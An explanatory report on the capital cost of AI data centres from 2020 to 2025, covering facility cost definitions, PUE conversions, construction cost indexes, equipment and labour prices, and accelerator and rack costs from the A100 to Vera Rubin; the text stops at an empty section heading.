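# What AI data centres cost to build from 2020 to 2025, and how that cost compares with AI companies' revenue

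## What is counted when people say what an AI data centre costs?

An AI data centre is one or more buildings that house specialised chips for training and running AI systems, along with the power and cooling equipment those chips need. The chips, called accelerators, are built for AI calculations and include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The main builders are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. They use some of the computing capacity themselves and rent some to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models and sell access to them.

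The largest AI data centres now reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of electrical capacity. That is enough to power around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a guide by the research institute Epoch AI to its database of such sites. Published costs range from under $7 million to nearly $40 million per megawatt. Much of that range comes from differences in which costs people include and how they measure capacity, rather than from differences in prices.

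### The parts of a data centre

A site needs land and a building shell. Its electrical equipment includes a substation to take power from the grid, transformers and switchgear to distribute it, batteries to bridge short interruptions and, usually, diesel generators for longer ones. Some sites also have their own power plants. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that serves OpenAI, was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

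The cooling an AI data centre needs depends on how tightly its chips are packed. According to Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat.

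The next cost is the computers. A server combines accelerators with ordinary processors and memory, and networking equipment connects thousands of servers so that they can work on one calculation.

Facility cost is the capital cost of everything except the computing hardware: land, building, electrical and cooling equipment, and construction labour. Hardware cost covers servers, the accelerators inside them, and networking. All-in cost is the sum of the two.

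Little of the facility cost pays for the building itself. In *Data centre construction cost trends*, Turner & Townsend, a project-management company that publishes a yearly index of construction costs, breaks down the cost of liquid-cooled centres in the United States. Electrical systems account for 48%, mechanical systems (chiefly cooling) for 33%, the contractor's site costs and fees for 10%, and the shell and architectural work for 9%. In air-cooled centres, the shell accounts for 14% and mechanical systems for 22%.

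### How $12 million and $40 million can both be right

Two companies can give different costs for the same data centre and both be right. One might count only the facility, at $12 million per megawatt, while the other adds $28 million per megawatt for the computers and reports $40 million.

People leave out the computers because a property developer often puts up the building with its power and cooling, then leases it to a tenant who brings the machines. The property-services company JLL, in its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, gives a worldwide average of $10.7 million per megawatt for 2025, which covers only what it calls the shell and core. The tenant's technical fit-out for AI can add as much as $25 million per megawatt, so the shell-and-core figure can leave out up to 70% of the total cost.

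Facility figures can also cover different things, even under the same label. Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* lists "shell and core" as one of seven headings, alongside architectural fit-out, mechanical and electrical fit-out, mechanical and electrical equipment, and the contractor's site costs, margin and contingency. On a building that costs $10 million per megawatt, the shell and architectural work together would come to roughly $1 million per megawatt. JLL's "shell and core" figure is more than ten times that, so it must include most of the power and cooling plant.

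KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) uses "construction cost" even more narrowly, to mean the builder's scope of work without the equipment that the owner buys and hands over for installation. In Spain, that equipment adds $3.5 million per megawatt, raising the total from $6.7 million to $10.2 million per megawatt, close to JLL's worldwide average.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an all-in estimate of $38 million per megawatt, including land, utility works and computers. The table compares the four. Turner & Townsend's index uses dollars per watt, and one dollar per watt equals $1 million per megawatt or $1 billion per gigawatt.

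| Source | Cost per megawatt | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | $6.7m (Spain) to $8.5m (UK) | The builder's base specification for leasing | Owner-supplied equipment, tenant's fit-out, substations, fibre connections |
| JLL | $10.7m (world average, 2025) | Shell and core, in JLL's broad sense | Tenant's fit-out, including the computers |
| Turner & Townsend | $9.5m (Charlotte) to $13.3m (Silicon Valley) | Building, electrical and cooling equipment, contractor's costs | Land, utility works, site works, professional fees, computers |
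| Epoch AI | $38m | Facility, land, utility works, servers and networking | Running costs |

Two of these sources also price a kind of building that few AI companies now want. KPMG's benchmark covers ordinary cloud data centres, and Turner & Townsend's index covers an air-cooled data centre of 30 to 50 megawatts. Turner & Townsend found a 7–10% premium for liquid cooling in the United States. An estimate for an AI site based on the index has to add that premium and the cost of the substation and land.

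### IT power and facility power

Builders describe data centres by electrical capacity, because power limits how many chips a site can run. But "a megawatt" has two common meanings. IT power is the capacity available to the computers alone. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio between them:

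PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A site with one gigawatt of IT power and a PUE of 1.25 needs 1.25 gigawatts of facility power. If the site costs $40 billion, that is $40 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $40 billion ÷ 1.25 = $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The total cost is the same either way. Dividing a cost per gigawatt of IT power by the PUE gives the cost per gigawatt of facility power, and multiplying by the PUE converts it back.

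It is hard to know which power usage effectiveness (PUE) to use. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, promoted the measure from 2006 as a way to compare efficiency. IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* gives the usual calculation as the energy a site consumes divided by the energy its computers consume. Operators normally report an average over a period such as a year, and Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Capital cost depends instead on the equipment, including cooling, that a site needs at full load on a hot day. Epoch AI calls the ratio under those conditions peak PUE, and assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence about a site. At $40 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a PUE of 1.2 gives $33.3 billion per gigawatt of facility power and a PUE of 1.4 gives $28.6 billion, a difference of almost $5 billion per gigawatt.

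The cost per gigawatt can appear to fall when the measure of power changes. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Its current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which also includes the switches and management computers outside the servers. Epoch AI puts IT power at 1.14 times server power. Since $44 billion ÷ 1.14 is $38.6 billion, nearly all of the apparent drop comes from the change of unit. Both figures equal about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

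Data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, because machines are sometimes idle or under maintenance. Dividing a site's cost by its average power use therefore gives a much higher cost per watt than dividing it by capacity, as the builder does.

### Per megawatt, per accelerator, per unit of computing

Cost per megawatt shows how much capital it takes to put a given amount of power to use. The measure is useful because companies announce their plans in gigawatts and wait years for grid connections.

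Cost per accelerator measures the cost of putting one more chip to work, which is much more than the price of the chip. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a 72-GPU rack at $5.9 million, or about $82,000 per GPU. About $35,000 of the $82,000 paid for physical infrastructure.

Modelling compute growth ultimately requires the cost per unit of computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Epoch AI defines it as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a chip that can do twice as many counts as two. Chips usually fall short of this theoretical peak in real work, and which of two chips is faster can depend on the task or the number format.

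Converting accelerators to megawatts takes three steps, because each layer of equipment adds to the power the chip draws. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to get server power, then by 1.14 to get IT power, then by 1.4 to get facility power. An accelerator that draws one kilowatt therefore needs about 1.74 kilowatts of IT power and 2.44 kilowatts of facility power. One megawatt of IT power supports about 573 of these accelerators, and one megawatt of facility power supports about 410. At an all-in cost of $40 million per megawatt of IT power, each accelerator accounts for about $70,000.

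The three measures can move in different directions at once. Suppose a new accelerator costs 50% more than its predecessor, including its share of the facility, draws 50% more power, and does 2.5 times as many calculations. Cost per accelerator then rises by 50%, cost per megawatt stays the same, and cost per unit of computing falls by 40%. This example is plausible because Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time.

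### Money spent, money promised

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. In a model of a one-gigawatt centre, Epoch AI counts servers, networking, the facility, substations and fibre links as capital. Running costs are recurring costs for electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and water. Land is harder to classify because it does not wear out. In the same model, Epoch AI counts land as a yearly cost, equal to the return that the money tied up in it could have earned elsewhere, but in its estimates for individual sites it includes the purchase of the land in the capital cost.

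Site estimates and company accounts differ in timing. Epoch AI estimates the capital a centre needs by the time it starts operating, but the owner may have borrowed that money and may repay it over many years. A year's capex buys assets that stay in use after that year, so a fair comparison with annual revenue has to spread the capex over the assets' useful life.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing in future years, so it is not present spending or capex for the buyer. If an AI developer agrees to pay a cloud company $100 billion over five years, and the cloud company spends $40 billion on a data centre to serve the contract, that $40 billion is the cloud company's capex. The developer will have a running cost of around $20 billion a year once the computing arrives. Adding the $100 billion commitment to the $40 billion of capex, and reporting $140 billion of AI investment,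 counts the same machines twice.

An announced investment total is weaker evidence than any of these. It may cover many years and several construction phases, and it may combine buildings, chips and power plants. Plans also shrink. Epoch AI records that the developer Crusoe cut its planned Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Industry forecasts can also combine different costs. JLL expects the sector to need $3 trillion by 2030, but that figure includes $1.2 trillion of property value and $1–2 trillion of tenants' equipment, for data centres of every kind.

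### Who builds, who owns the chips, who earns the revenue

Alphabet builds data centres, owns the chips inside them and sells its own AI models. Elsewhere, companies often divide these roles. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle supplies the computing and OpenAI uses it. In New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon built the centre and Anthropic uses it.

Each company in such a chain records the money it receives as revenue. If customers pay an AI developer $10 billion and the developer pays $6 billion of that to a cloud company for computing, the two companies together report $16 billion of revenue, although customers have paid only $10 billion.

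Any comparison of cost with revenue therefore has to specify whose cost and whose revenue. Dividing Amazon's capex by its revenue shows whether Amazon can afford to build, but much of that revenue comes from retail. Dividing Anthropic's computing bill by its revenue shows whether its business covers its computing costs. Dividing the capex of all the builders by the revenue of all the AI developers comes closer to showing whether AI pays for the construction, although the builders also use the centres for their own products. These ratios can rarely be calculated for a single site. Epoch AI notes that a centre's rental arrangements are often secret, and that researchers sometimes cannot tell who uses a centre or how much of it they use.

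### Dollars of which year

Company accounts and construction indexes normally use nominal dollars, which are not adjusted for inflation. If a facility cost $10 million per megawatt in 2020 and $13 million in 2025, the nominal rise is 30%. If consumer prices rose by 25% over the same years, the inflation-adjusted rise is 4%, because 1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04.

The choice of price index matters too. Turner & Townsend's 2025 index found that the cost per watt of a traditional data centre rose by 5.5% in a year, while construction costs in general rose by 4.2%, so data centres became only about 1% more expensive relative to other buildings. In 2026, US data centre construction costs rose by 13%, according to the newer index reported in International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). At that rate, a figure of $10 million per megawatt becomes $11.3 million within a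 year, so even a recent estimate should be given with its date. Comparing capex and revenue from the same year requires no adjustment for inflation, since it affects both sides of the ratio.

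## What happened to the cost of the building, power and cooling equipment?

Facility cost rose by about 39% between 2020 and 2025. JLL's worldwide average went from $7.7 million to $10.7 million per megawatt, a compound growth rate of 6.8% a year:

(10.7 ÷ 7.7)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.068

US consumer prices rose by about 24% over the same years, so the increase after inflation was about 12%, or 2.2% a year. These figures are for ordinary air-cooled data centres. AI data centres cost more to build, and records of their costs cover a much shorter period.

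### The series year by year

JLL gives averages for 2020 and 2025 but not for the years between. Turner & Townsend's index covers most of that period. DigiWorld's *Data centre sector eyes key emerging markets to deliver on soaring demand* reports that the index rose by 6% from 2022 to 2023, and Turner & Townsend reports rises of 9.0% in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. Together, these come to 22% over three years, or 6.8% a year, which matches the annual rise in JLL's averages from 2020 to 2025.

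Only the 2020 and 2025 figures per megawatt are published averages. The figures for 2022 to 2024 are estimates, calculated backwards from JLL's 2025 average using the cost increases reported by Turner & Townsend. The 2021 figure is also an estimate, and assumes steady growth from 2020 to 2022. The third column converts the figures per megawatt to 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index. The last column is a separate US series from the construction-data company Gordian, published in Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction costs for 2025*.

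| Year | World average per megawatt | The same in 2025 dollars | US cost per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7m | $9.6m | $381 |
| 2021 | $8.2m | $9.8m | $385 |
| 2022 | $8.8m | $9.7m | $409 |
| 2023 | $9.3m | $9.8m | $448 |
| 2024 | $10.1m | $10.4m | $469 |
| 2025 | $10.7m | $10.7m | $497 |

After inflation, the cost per megawatt barely changed until 2023, and most of the real increase came in 2024 and 2025. That timing would fit the AI boom, but it depends heavily on the 9.0% increase that Turner & Townsend reports for 2024. Gordian's figure, however, rose fastest in 2023, by 9.4%.

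Gordian's series also grew more slowly overall, by 30.5% in five years, or 5.5% a year, which is only about 1% a year above inflation. Gordian prices a model one-storey building by floor area, so its series reflects rises in labour and material prices but can miss the cost of fitting more electrical and cooling equipment into the same space. JLL's series is better suited to a cost model based on megawatts.

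### How Turner & Townsend makes its index

For the 2025 edition, Turner & Townsend collected costs from more than 300 current or recent projects in over 20 countries. It adjusted them to match its standard centre, which is air-cooled, has 30 to 50 megawatts of IT power and serves a single large cloud company. The cost per watt of a centre that houses many customers can be up to 15% higher or lower.

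Three of the index's seven cost headings cover the contractor's site costs, margin and contingency, so the index can rise when contractors charge higher margins in a busy market, even if material prices stay the same. Exchange rates also matter, because the company converts every figure to dollars. It notes that a weaker dollar helped push European Union cities up the 2025 ranking.

The index mostly covers cloud data centres, so its series for AI data centres is short. Turner & Townsend says that extensive worldwide data on AI centres is not yet available. On AI centres, its 2025 edition only compares air-cooled and liquid-cooled buildings in the United States.

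Its survey of industry experts suggests that the index may understate what AI builders were paying. In 2025, 47% of respondents reported that contractors' bids had risen by 6–15% in a year, and another 21% reported a rise of more than 15%, so about two-thirds had seen larger increases than the index's 5.5%.

### Costs accelerated in the United States in 2026

Turner & Townsend's next edition, from late 2026, found that US costs rose 13%. According to International Business Times, that was more than twice the worldwide rate and about three times the average annual rise of the past decade. The worldwide rise must therefore have been below 6.5%, which is consistent with JLL's forecast of a 6% increase to $11.3 million per megawatt. A model of US construction costs needs a higher growth rate for 2026 than a worldwide model.

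The property-services company Cushman & Wakefield found a similar acceleration in its guide to the United States and Canada. IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026) reports that the guide's costs per megawatt rose 21% between the late 2024 and August 2026 editions. That is 11% to 12% a year if the editions' prices are 21 months apart. General inflation over the whole period was about 5%, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*.

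Cushman & Wakefield puts the cost of building a data centre at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding chips. The top of that range is far above Turner & Townsend's figure for any US city, partly because the two companies count different things. Cushman & Wakefield includes land, which accounts for 7% of the cost of building on an undeveloped site, and a contingency reserve of another 16%, which a builder may not spend in full.

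### Costs differ more between countries than between years

In 2025, a watt of capacity cost about two and a half times as much to build in Tokyo as in Shanghai. The 2025 Shanghai figure is from Ngo (2025), *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*, and the 2026 figures are from Technical Review Middle East, *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*.

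| City | 2025, per watt | 2026, per watt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | $15.2 | $18.28 | +20% |
| Zurich | $14.2 | $15.93 | +12% |
| Singapore | $14.53 | $15.39 | +6% |
| Silicon Valley | $13.3 | $15.01 | +13% |
| Shanghai | $6.12 | $5.79 | −5% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because Turner & Townsend changed the size of its standard building to 60 megawatts in 2026. Larger buildings usually cost less per watt, so the change may hide some of the increase.

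Turner & Townsend attributes the high prices at the top of the ranking to scarce land, few contractors and local labour conditions. The index excludes land purchases, but scarce land can still raise construction costs by forcing builders to add floors. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) adds 20% for a multistorey building in the Americas.

Construction cost just under $10 per watt in Atlanta, Phoenix and Columbus in 2025, near the bottom of the US range. Costs in much of Europe were within that range too, at $10.0 in Dublin and Madrid, $10.8 in Paris and Amsterdam, and $12.4 in Oslo. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's data-centre allure costs at least a third lower*, puts the cost at $6–7 per watt in India, compared with roughly $10–14 in the United States.

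Growth rates for single countries are less reliable than these levels. Cushman & Wakefield's *APAC Data Centre Construction Cost Guide 2025* (2025) found that cost inflation across Asia Pacific had slowed from 4.9% to 3.8%. A year later, the company reported rises of 22.7% in Singapore, 20.9% in Japan and 3.8% in Australia, according to Ready Media's *Power Play* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield's figure for Japan is close to Turner & Townsend's for Tokyo, but its figure for Singapore is almost four times Turner & Townsend's.

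### What liquid cooling and denser racks add

JLL estimates the premium for liquid cooling at 10%, and Turner & Townsend estimates it at 7–10%. The premium is small because savings elsewhere offset much of the extra spending on cooling.

For an air-cooled centre that costs $10 million per megawatt, a premium of 8.5% and Turner & Townsend's breakdown of costs imply that the cost of mechanical systems rises from $2.2 million to $3.6 million per megawatt. The shell and architectural work falls from $1.4 million to $1.0 million, because denser racks need less floor space for the same power. Electrical systems fall slightly, from $5.4 million to $5.2 million, and the contractor's site costs and fees rise by about $0.1 million.

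AI centres may also need less backup equipment than cloud centres, depending on how reliable they have to be, according to Turner & Townsend. Cloud companies promise customers uninterrupted service, so they pay for spare power sources and duplicate distribution.

Adding the premium for liquid cooling to JLL's 2025 average brings the cost of a liquid-cooled centre to $11.4–11.8 million per megawatt. Compared with the cost of an air-cooled centre in 2020, that is growth of 8–9% a year, instead of 6.8% without the premium. But the switch to liquid cooling raises the cost per megawatt only once, so a forecast should not assume the faster rate will continue.

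Rack density has a much larger effect on the cost per square foot. ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* (2026) found that the average cost of a new US data centre project more than doubled in a year, from $438 million to $1 billion, while the average floor area grew by only 9.2%. The company attributes the increase to more expensive materials and more complex buildings. Since none of the material prices it tracks rose by more than 23%, most of the increase probably came from fitting more power and cooling into each building.

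### Equipment and materials

Electrical systems account for about half of construction cost, so their prices affect it most. The table combines price rises from Cushman & Wakefield's guide, as reported by CRE Daily, with those ConstructConnect reports for the year to mid-2026. The two sources' categories do not match exactly. For example, ConstructConnect tracks copper wire, and its cooling category covers commercial refrigeration and air conditioning.

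| Item | December 2021 to early 2026 | Year to mid-2026 | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | +60% | +8.5% | 38–63 weeks (medium-voltage) |
| Copper | +46% | +17.9% | |
| Generators and motors | +33% | | 60–100 weeks (generators) |
| Cooling equipment | +32% | +4.5% | |
| Transformers | +29% | +7.8% | 68–113 weeks (pad-mounted) |
| Steel mill products | | +22.5% | |

The cost of switchgear rose by nearly 12% a year over the longer period. The costs of transformers, generators and cooling equipment rose by 6–7% a year, close to the rate for the facility as a whole. The longer series begins in December 2021, so it leaves out any increases during the first two years of the pandemic.

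Long delivery times suggest that manufacturers lack capacity. JLL puts the average wait for data centre equipment in the United States at 42 weeks, 83% longer than in 2019. Developers order some items up to two years ahead, and large developers keep 6 to 12 months' stock of critical components, which ties up money before construction begins.

Equipment and material prices probably explain only part of the 13% rise in US costs in 2026. If each part of the cost in Turner & Townsend's breakdown of an air-cooled centre had risen as fast as the related equipment or materials, the total would have risen by roughly 6 to 10%. Labour and contractors' charges would have to account for the rest. Electrical systems, at 54% of the cost and with prices up about 8%, would add 4 to 5 percentage points. Mechanical systems would add 1 point if they followed air-conditioning equipment, or 2.5 if they followed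 steel pipe, which rose by 11.1%. The shell would add half a point if it followed concrete, which rose by 3.5%, or 3 points if it followed steel.

### Labour and contractors' margins

The evidence on labour comes mainly from surveys. S&P Global (2026) asks companies whether they expect subcontractors' prices to rise over the next six months, and scores the answers on an index where 50 is neutral. In August 2026 the index was 78.3. It was 100 for mechanical and electrical trades in the US Northeast, Midwest and West, and 50 for civil trades, such as earthmoving and foundations, in the Northeast and West. Respondents also reported growing labour shortages as data centre construction expanded.

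That pattern suggests a shortage of the trades that data centres need. Construction costs in general were rising far more slowly. Turner & Townsend's *Growth of AI infrastructure driving job creation in global construction market* forecasts that they will rise by 4.5% worldwide in 2026. The same release describes contractors and suppliers turning towards technology projects, where margins are often higher.

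Paul Barry, who leads Turner & Townsend's data centre work in North America, told International Business Times that contractors were also building extra financial protection against risk into their prices. None of these sources separates wages from margins, so it is unclear how much of the increase would remain if building slowed.

### Land with power

US prices for data centre sites of at least 50 acres rose by 23%, from $4.39 per square foot in 2023 to $5.40 in 2024, according to an earlier Cushman & Wakefield guide cited in Building Design+Construction's *Data center demand pivots to larger sites, emerging markets* (2024). Competition was strongest for sites that came with power commitments, and developers pay more for them.

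But land is only 7% of the cost of a new site, so a 23% rise in its price adds about 1.6% to the total. Neither JLL's average nor Turner & Townsend's index includes land, so land prices do not explain the increases in those series.

Waiting times show the shortage of power more clearly. JLL puts the average wait for a grid connection in the main data centre markets at more than four years. In Turner & Townsend's 2026 survey, according to Technical Review Middle East, 52% of respondents said connections typically took one to two years and 32% said they took longer.

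### What holds costs down

Large campuses save money by spreading design work, site preparation and purchasing over several connected buildings. Turner & Townsend says these savings are harder to achieve on smaller campuses or when a builder adds capacity in stages, but it does not estimate how large they are.

Experience also lowers costs. Lagos entered the index in 2024 as the seventh most expensive market, because builders there had to create new supply chains and train people for unfamiliar work. A year later it had dropped to 27th, at $10.5 per watt. Turner & Townsend expects other new markets to have the same early spike in costs.

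When data centres repeat a design, manufacturers can assemble more of the power and cooling systems as modules in a factory and ship them to the site, which shortens installation and reduces construction costs. JLL estimates that annual sales of modular systems and very small data centres could grow from $11 billion in 2025 to $48 billion in 2030. It also expects regional assembly hubs to cut the cost of transporting modules by up to 40%, though transport is only part of a module's price.

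These savings have only slowed the increase in costs. Every worldwide average cited here still rose each year, and the US figures for 2026 show that prices rose fastest when builders were working at their largest scale.

### On-site gas power

Some builders now also pay for a power plant. JLL expects natural gas to play a major role at US sites, both as a temporary supply while builders wait for a grid connection and, increasingly, as a permanent one. Texas and Ireland have in effect begun to require some data centres to supply their own power. Some of the largest tenants are reluctant to use gas because they don't consider it sustainable.

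None of the facility estimates above lists a power plant among its costs. Emergency diesel generators are a different item. A model should therefore add on-site generation separately, using the plant's cost per kilowatt:

added cost per megawatt of IT power = plant cost per kilowatt × 1,000 × PUE

If a gas plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt and the site has a PUE of 1.25, the plant adds $2.5 million per megawatt of IT power. That would raise JLL's 2025 average by 23%. A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance. One spare for every four turbines in use would raise the added cost to $3.1 million per megawatt.

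Batteries cost much less because they supply power only for short periods. JLL expects their average price to fall below $90 per kilowatt-hour in 2026. At $90, enough batteries to supply one megawatt for four hours would cost about $360,000.

The cost of a power plant appears in different places depending on who owns it. If the data centre's owner buys the turbines, capital cost rises and the cost of electricity falls to fuel and maintenance. If an energy company owns them, it recovers its investment through the price of electricity, and the data centre's capital cost stays the same. Adding the turbines to capital cost while also charging a full market price for electricity counts the plant twice.

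## What happened to the cost of the accelerators?

The price of Nvidia's leading accelerator rose from about $15,000 in 2020 to about $37,000 in 2025. Over the same period, its power draw tripled and its calculations per second rose eightfold. The price per watt therefore fell slightly, and the price per unit of computing fell by about 70%.

### From the A100 to the GB200

Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020, the H100 in late 2022 and the GB200 in late 2024. The GB200 is a module with two GPUs and an ordinary processor, but the figures here are for one GPU. Performance is in quadrillions of 8-bit calculations per second, and the H100-equivalent is also based on 8-bit performance.

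| Accelerator | Price | Power | 8-bit performance | Price per watt | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | $15,000 | 400 W | 0.62 | $38 | $48,000 |
| H100, 2023 | $30,000 | 700 W | 1.98 | $43 | $30,000 |
| GB200, 2025 | $37,000 | 1,200 W | 5.0 | $31 | $15,000 |

In nominal dollars, over five years, the price per accelerator rose about 20% a year, the price per watt fell 4% a year and the price per H100-equivalent fell 21% a year.

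The power and performance figures for the A100 and H100 come from Nvidia's data sheets, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, gives the equivalent performance figure for the GB200. The GB200's power figure is calculated from Bernstein's estimates, which imply about 132 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 1.83 kilowatts per GPU. Dividing that by 1.53, Epoch AI's ratio of server power to chip power, gives 1.2 kilowatts for the GPU itself.

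Prices are less certain, because Nvidia rarely publishes them. In 2020 it listed an eight-GPU A100 server at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier estimate that such a server cost 1.66 times as much as its GPUs, which puts the GPUs alone at about $15,000 each. In 2022 and 2023 buyers paid $10,000 to $15,000 per GPU, according to Epoch AI.

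For the H100, Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 in 2023, when the chip was scarce, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These prices can be roughly checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the average was closer to $30,000. Its GB200 price is the middle of a range from $33,000 to $42,000, which it worked out mainly from the prices of whole racks.

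### Adding the servers and the network

The next table includes the cost of the server and the network. It also adds Google's TPU v7 and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB200's, Blackwell. Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026) reports Bernstein's October 2026 estimates, which the table uses for the last three systems: $4.13 million for a GB200 rack and $7.52 million for a Rubin rack, each with 72 GPUs, and $2.69 million for a TPU system with 64 chips.

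| System | Hardware cost per accelerator | Share for server and network | IT power per accelerator | Cost per watt of IT power | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | $31,000 | 51% | 0.81 kW | $38 | $97,000 |
| H100, 2023 | $42,000 | 28% | 1.42 kW | $29 | $42,000 |
| GB200 | $57,000 | 35% | 2.04 kW | $28 | $23,000 |
| TPU v7 | $42,000 | 37% | 1.39 kW | $30 | $18,000 |
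| Vera Rubin | $104,000 | 38% | 3.40 kW | $31 | $12,000 |

The A100 and H100 rows start from server prices of about $25,000 and $34,000 per GPU, which are multiplied by 1.23 to include the network between servers. Chip power is multiplied by 2.03 to get IT power. Both factors come from Pilz and colleagues. For the other rows, Bernstein puts rack power at 132 kilowatts for the GB200, 220 for Rubin and 80 for the TPU system, and assumes that racks use 90% of a site's IT power. The shares for the A100, H100 and GB200 use the chip prices in the first table. The H100's share would be about 40% if each GPU cost $24,000, as SemiAnalysis assumed when it estimated the server's price.

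From the A100 to Rubin, the hardware cost per accelerator more than tripled, while the cost per H100-equivalent fell by 88%. The cost per watt fell from $38 to $31, but the A100 figure uses a list price. Pilz and colleagues estimate that large buyers negotiate an average discount of 15%, which would lower the A100's cost to $32 per watt and put every generation between $28 and $32.

Moving from the GB200 to Rubin raises the cost per accelerator by 82% and the cost per watt by 9%, but cuts the cost per H100-equivalent by 48%. BofA estimates that a Blackwell rack costs about $3 million and a Rubin rack about $6 million, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*. Using the same rack power figures as in the first comparison, those prices imply that the cost per watt rises by 20% rather than 9%.

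Estimates of the cost of a GB200 rack range from HSBC's $2.6 million to Bernstein's $4.13 million, with SemiAnalysis at $3.2–3.5 million. Some of the gap may be due to whether the estimates include the equipment that connects racks to each other. Bernstein's breakdown of the Rubin rack includes about $500,000 for these connections, and adding 23% for such equipment to the middle of SemiAnalysis's GB200 range gives $4.12 million, close to Bernstein's estimate.

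The TPU row is the least certain. Bernstein values each TPU v7 at about $22,000 before memory, or $26,000 with it. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for the whole module, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. If Epoch AI is right, the 64-chip system would cost about $1.8 million and the cost per watt of IT power would drop to $20, well below that of any Nvidia system. The TPU's price has risen with each larger design, from $3,400 for the v4 in 2022 to $6,000 for the v5p in 2023 and $12,000 for the v7.

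Rubin's cost per watt also depends on how much power each chip is allowed to use. Bernstein's figures imply that a site with 100 megawatts of facility power can run about 25,600 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 in a configuration it calls MaxLPS. With 40,000 GPUs, the hardware would cost $42 per watt of site capacity instead of $27, and the site would need much less building and cooling equipment per chip. Nvidia counts the full peak performance of all 40,000 GPUs, but they may not sustain it on so little power.

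### The number format changes the answer

AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and halving the length usually doubles the speed. Nvidia also often advertises performance "with sparsity", a mode that skips some of the calculations and doubles the rating, but most AI work cannot use it. For example, the H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit calculations per second with sparsity, twice the figure that defines the H100-equivalent. All performance figures in the tables above are without sparsity.

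Press reports on Rubin have mixed up these formats. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜) gives Bernstein's 8-bit figures as 2,520 quadrillion calculations per second for a Rubin rack and 720 quadrillion for a Blackwell rack. Nvidia's specifications list 2,520 as Rubin's rating for training with 4-bit numbers, and 720 as both Blackwell's 4-bit rating without sparsity and its 8-bit rating with sparsity. The correct 8-bit figures without sparsity are 1,260 for Rubin and 360 for Blackwell. The ratio between the racks is 3.5 either way, but calculating the cost of 8-bit computing from the published figures would give half the correct cost for both racks.

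Rubin is not especially good value for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which many AI developers used for training before 8-bit numbers became common. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion of these calculations per second, only 1.6 times the GB200's 2.5 quadrillion.

| System | 16-bit performance per accelerator | Hardware cost per quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | $98,000 |
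| H100 | 0.99 | $42,000 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | $23,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 4.0 | $26,000 |

The cost of 16-bit computing fell by more than three-quarters from the A100 to the GB200, then rose by 14% with Rubin. Nearly all of Rubin's advantage per dollar therefore comes from designing the chip for 8-bit and 4-bit work. This source of savings is running out because, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further.

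Figures for peak calculations can understate progress in running finished models, because speed also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of its research, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Nvidia advertises a far larger gain for Rubin, claiming one-tenth of the GB200's cost per unit of text, but that is the seller's own figure and covers one model under one set of conditions.

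### What the average buyer got

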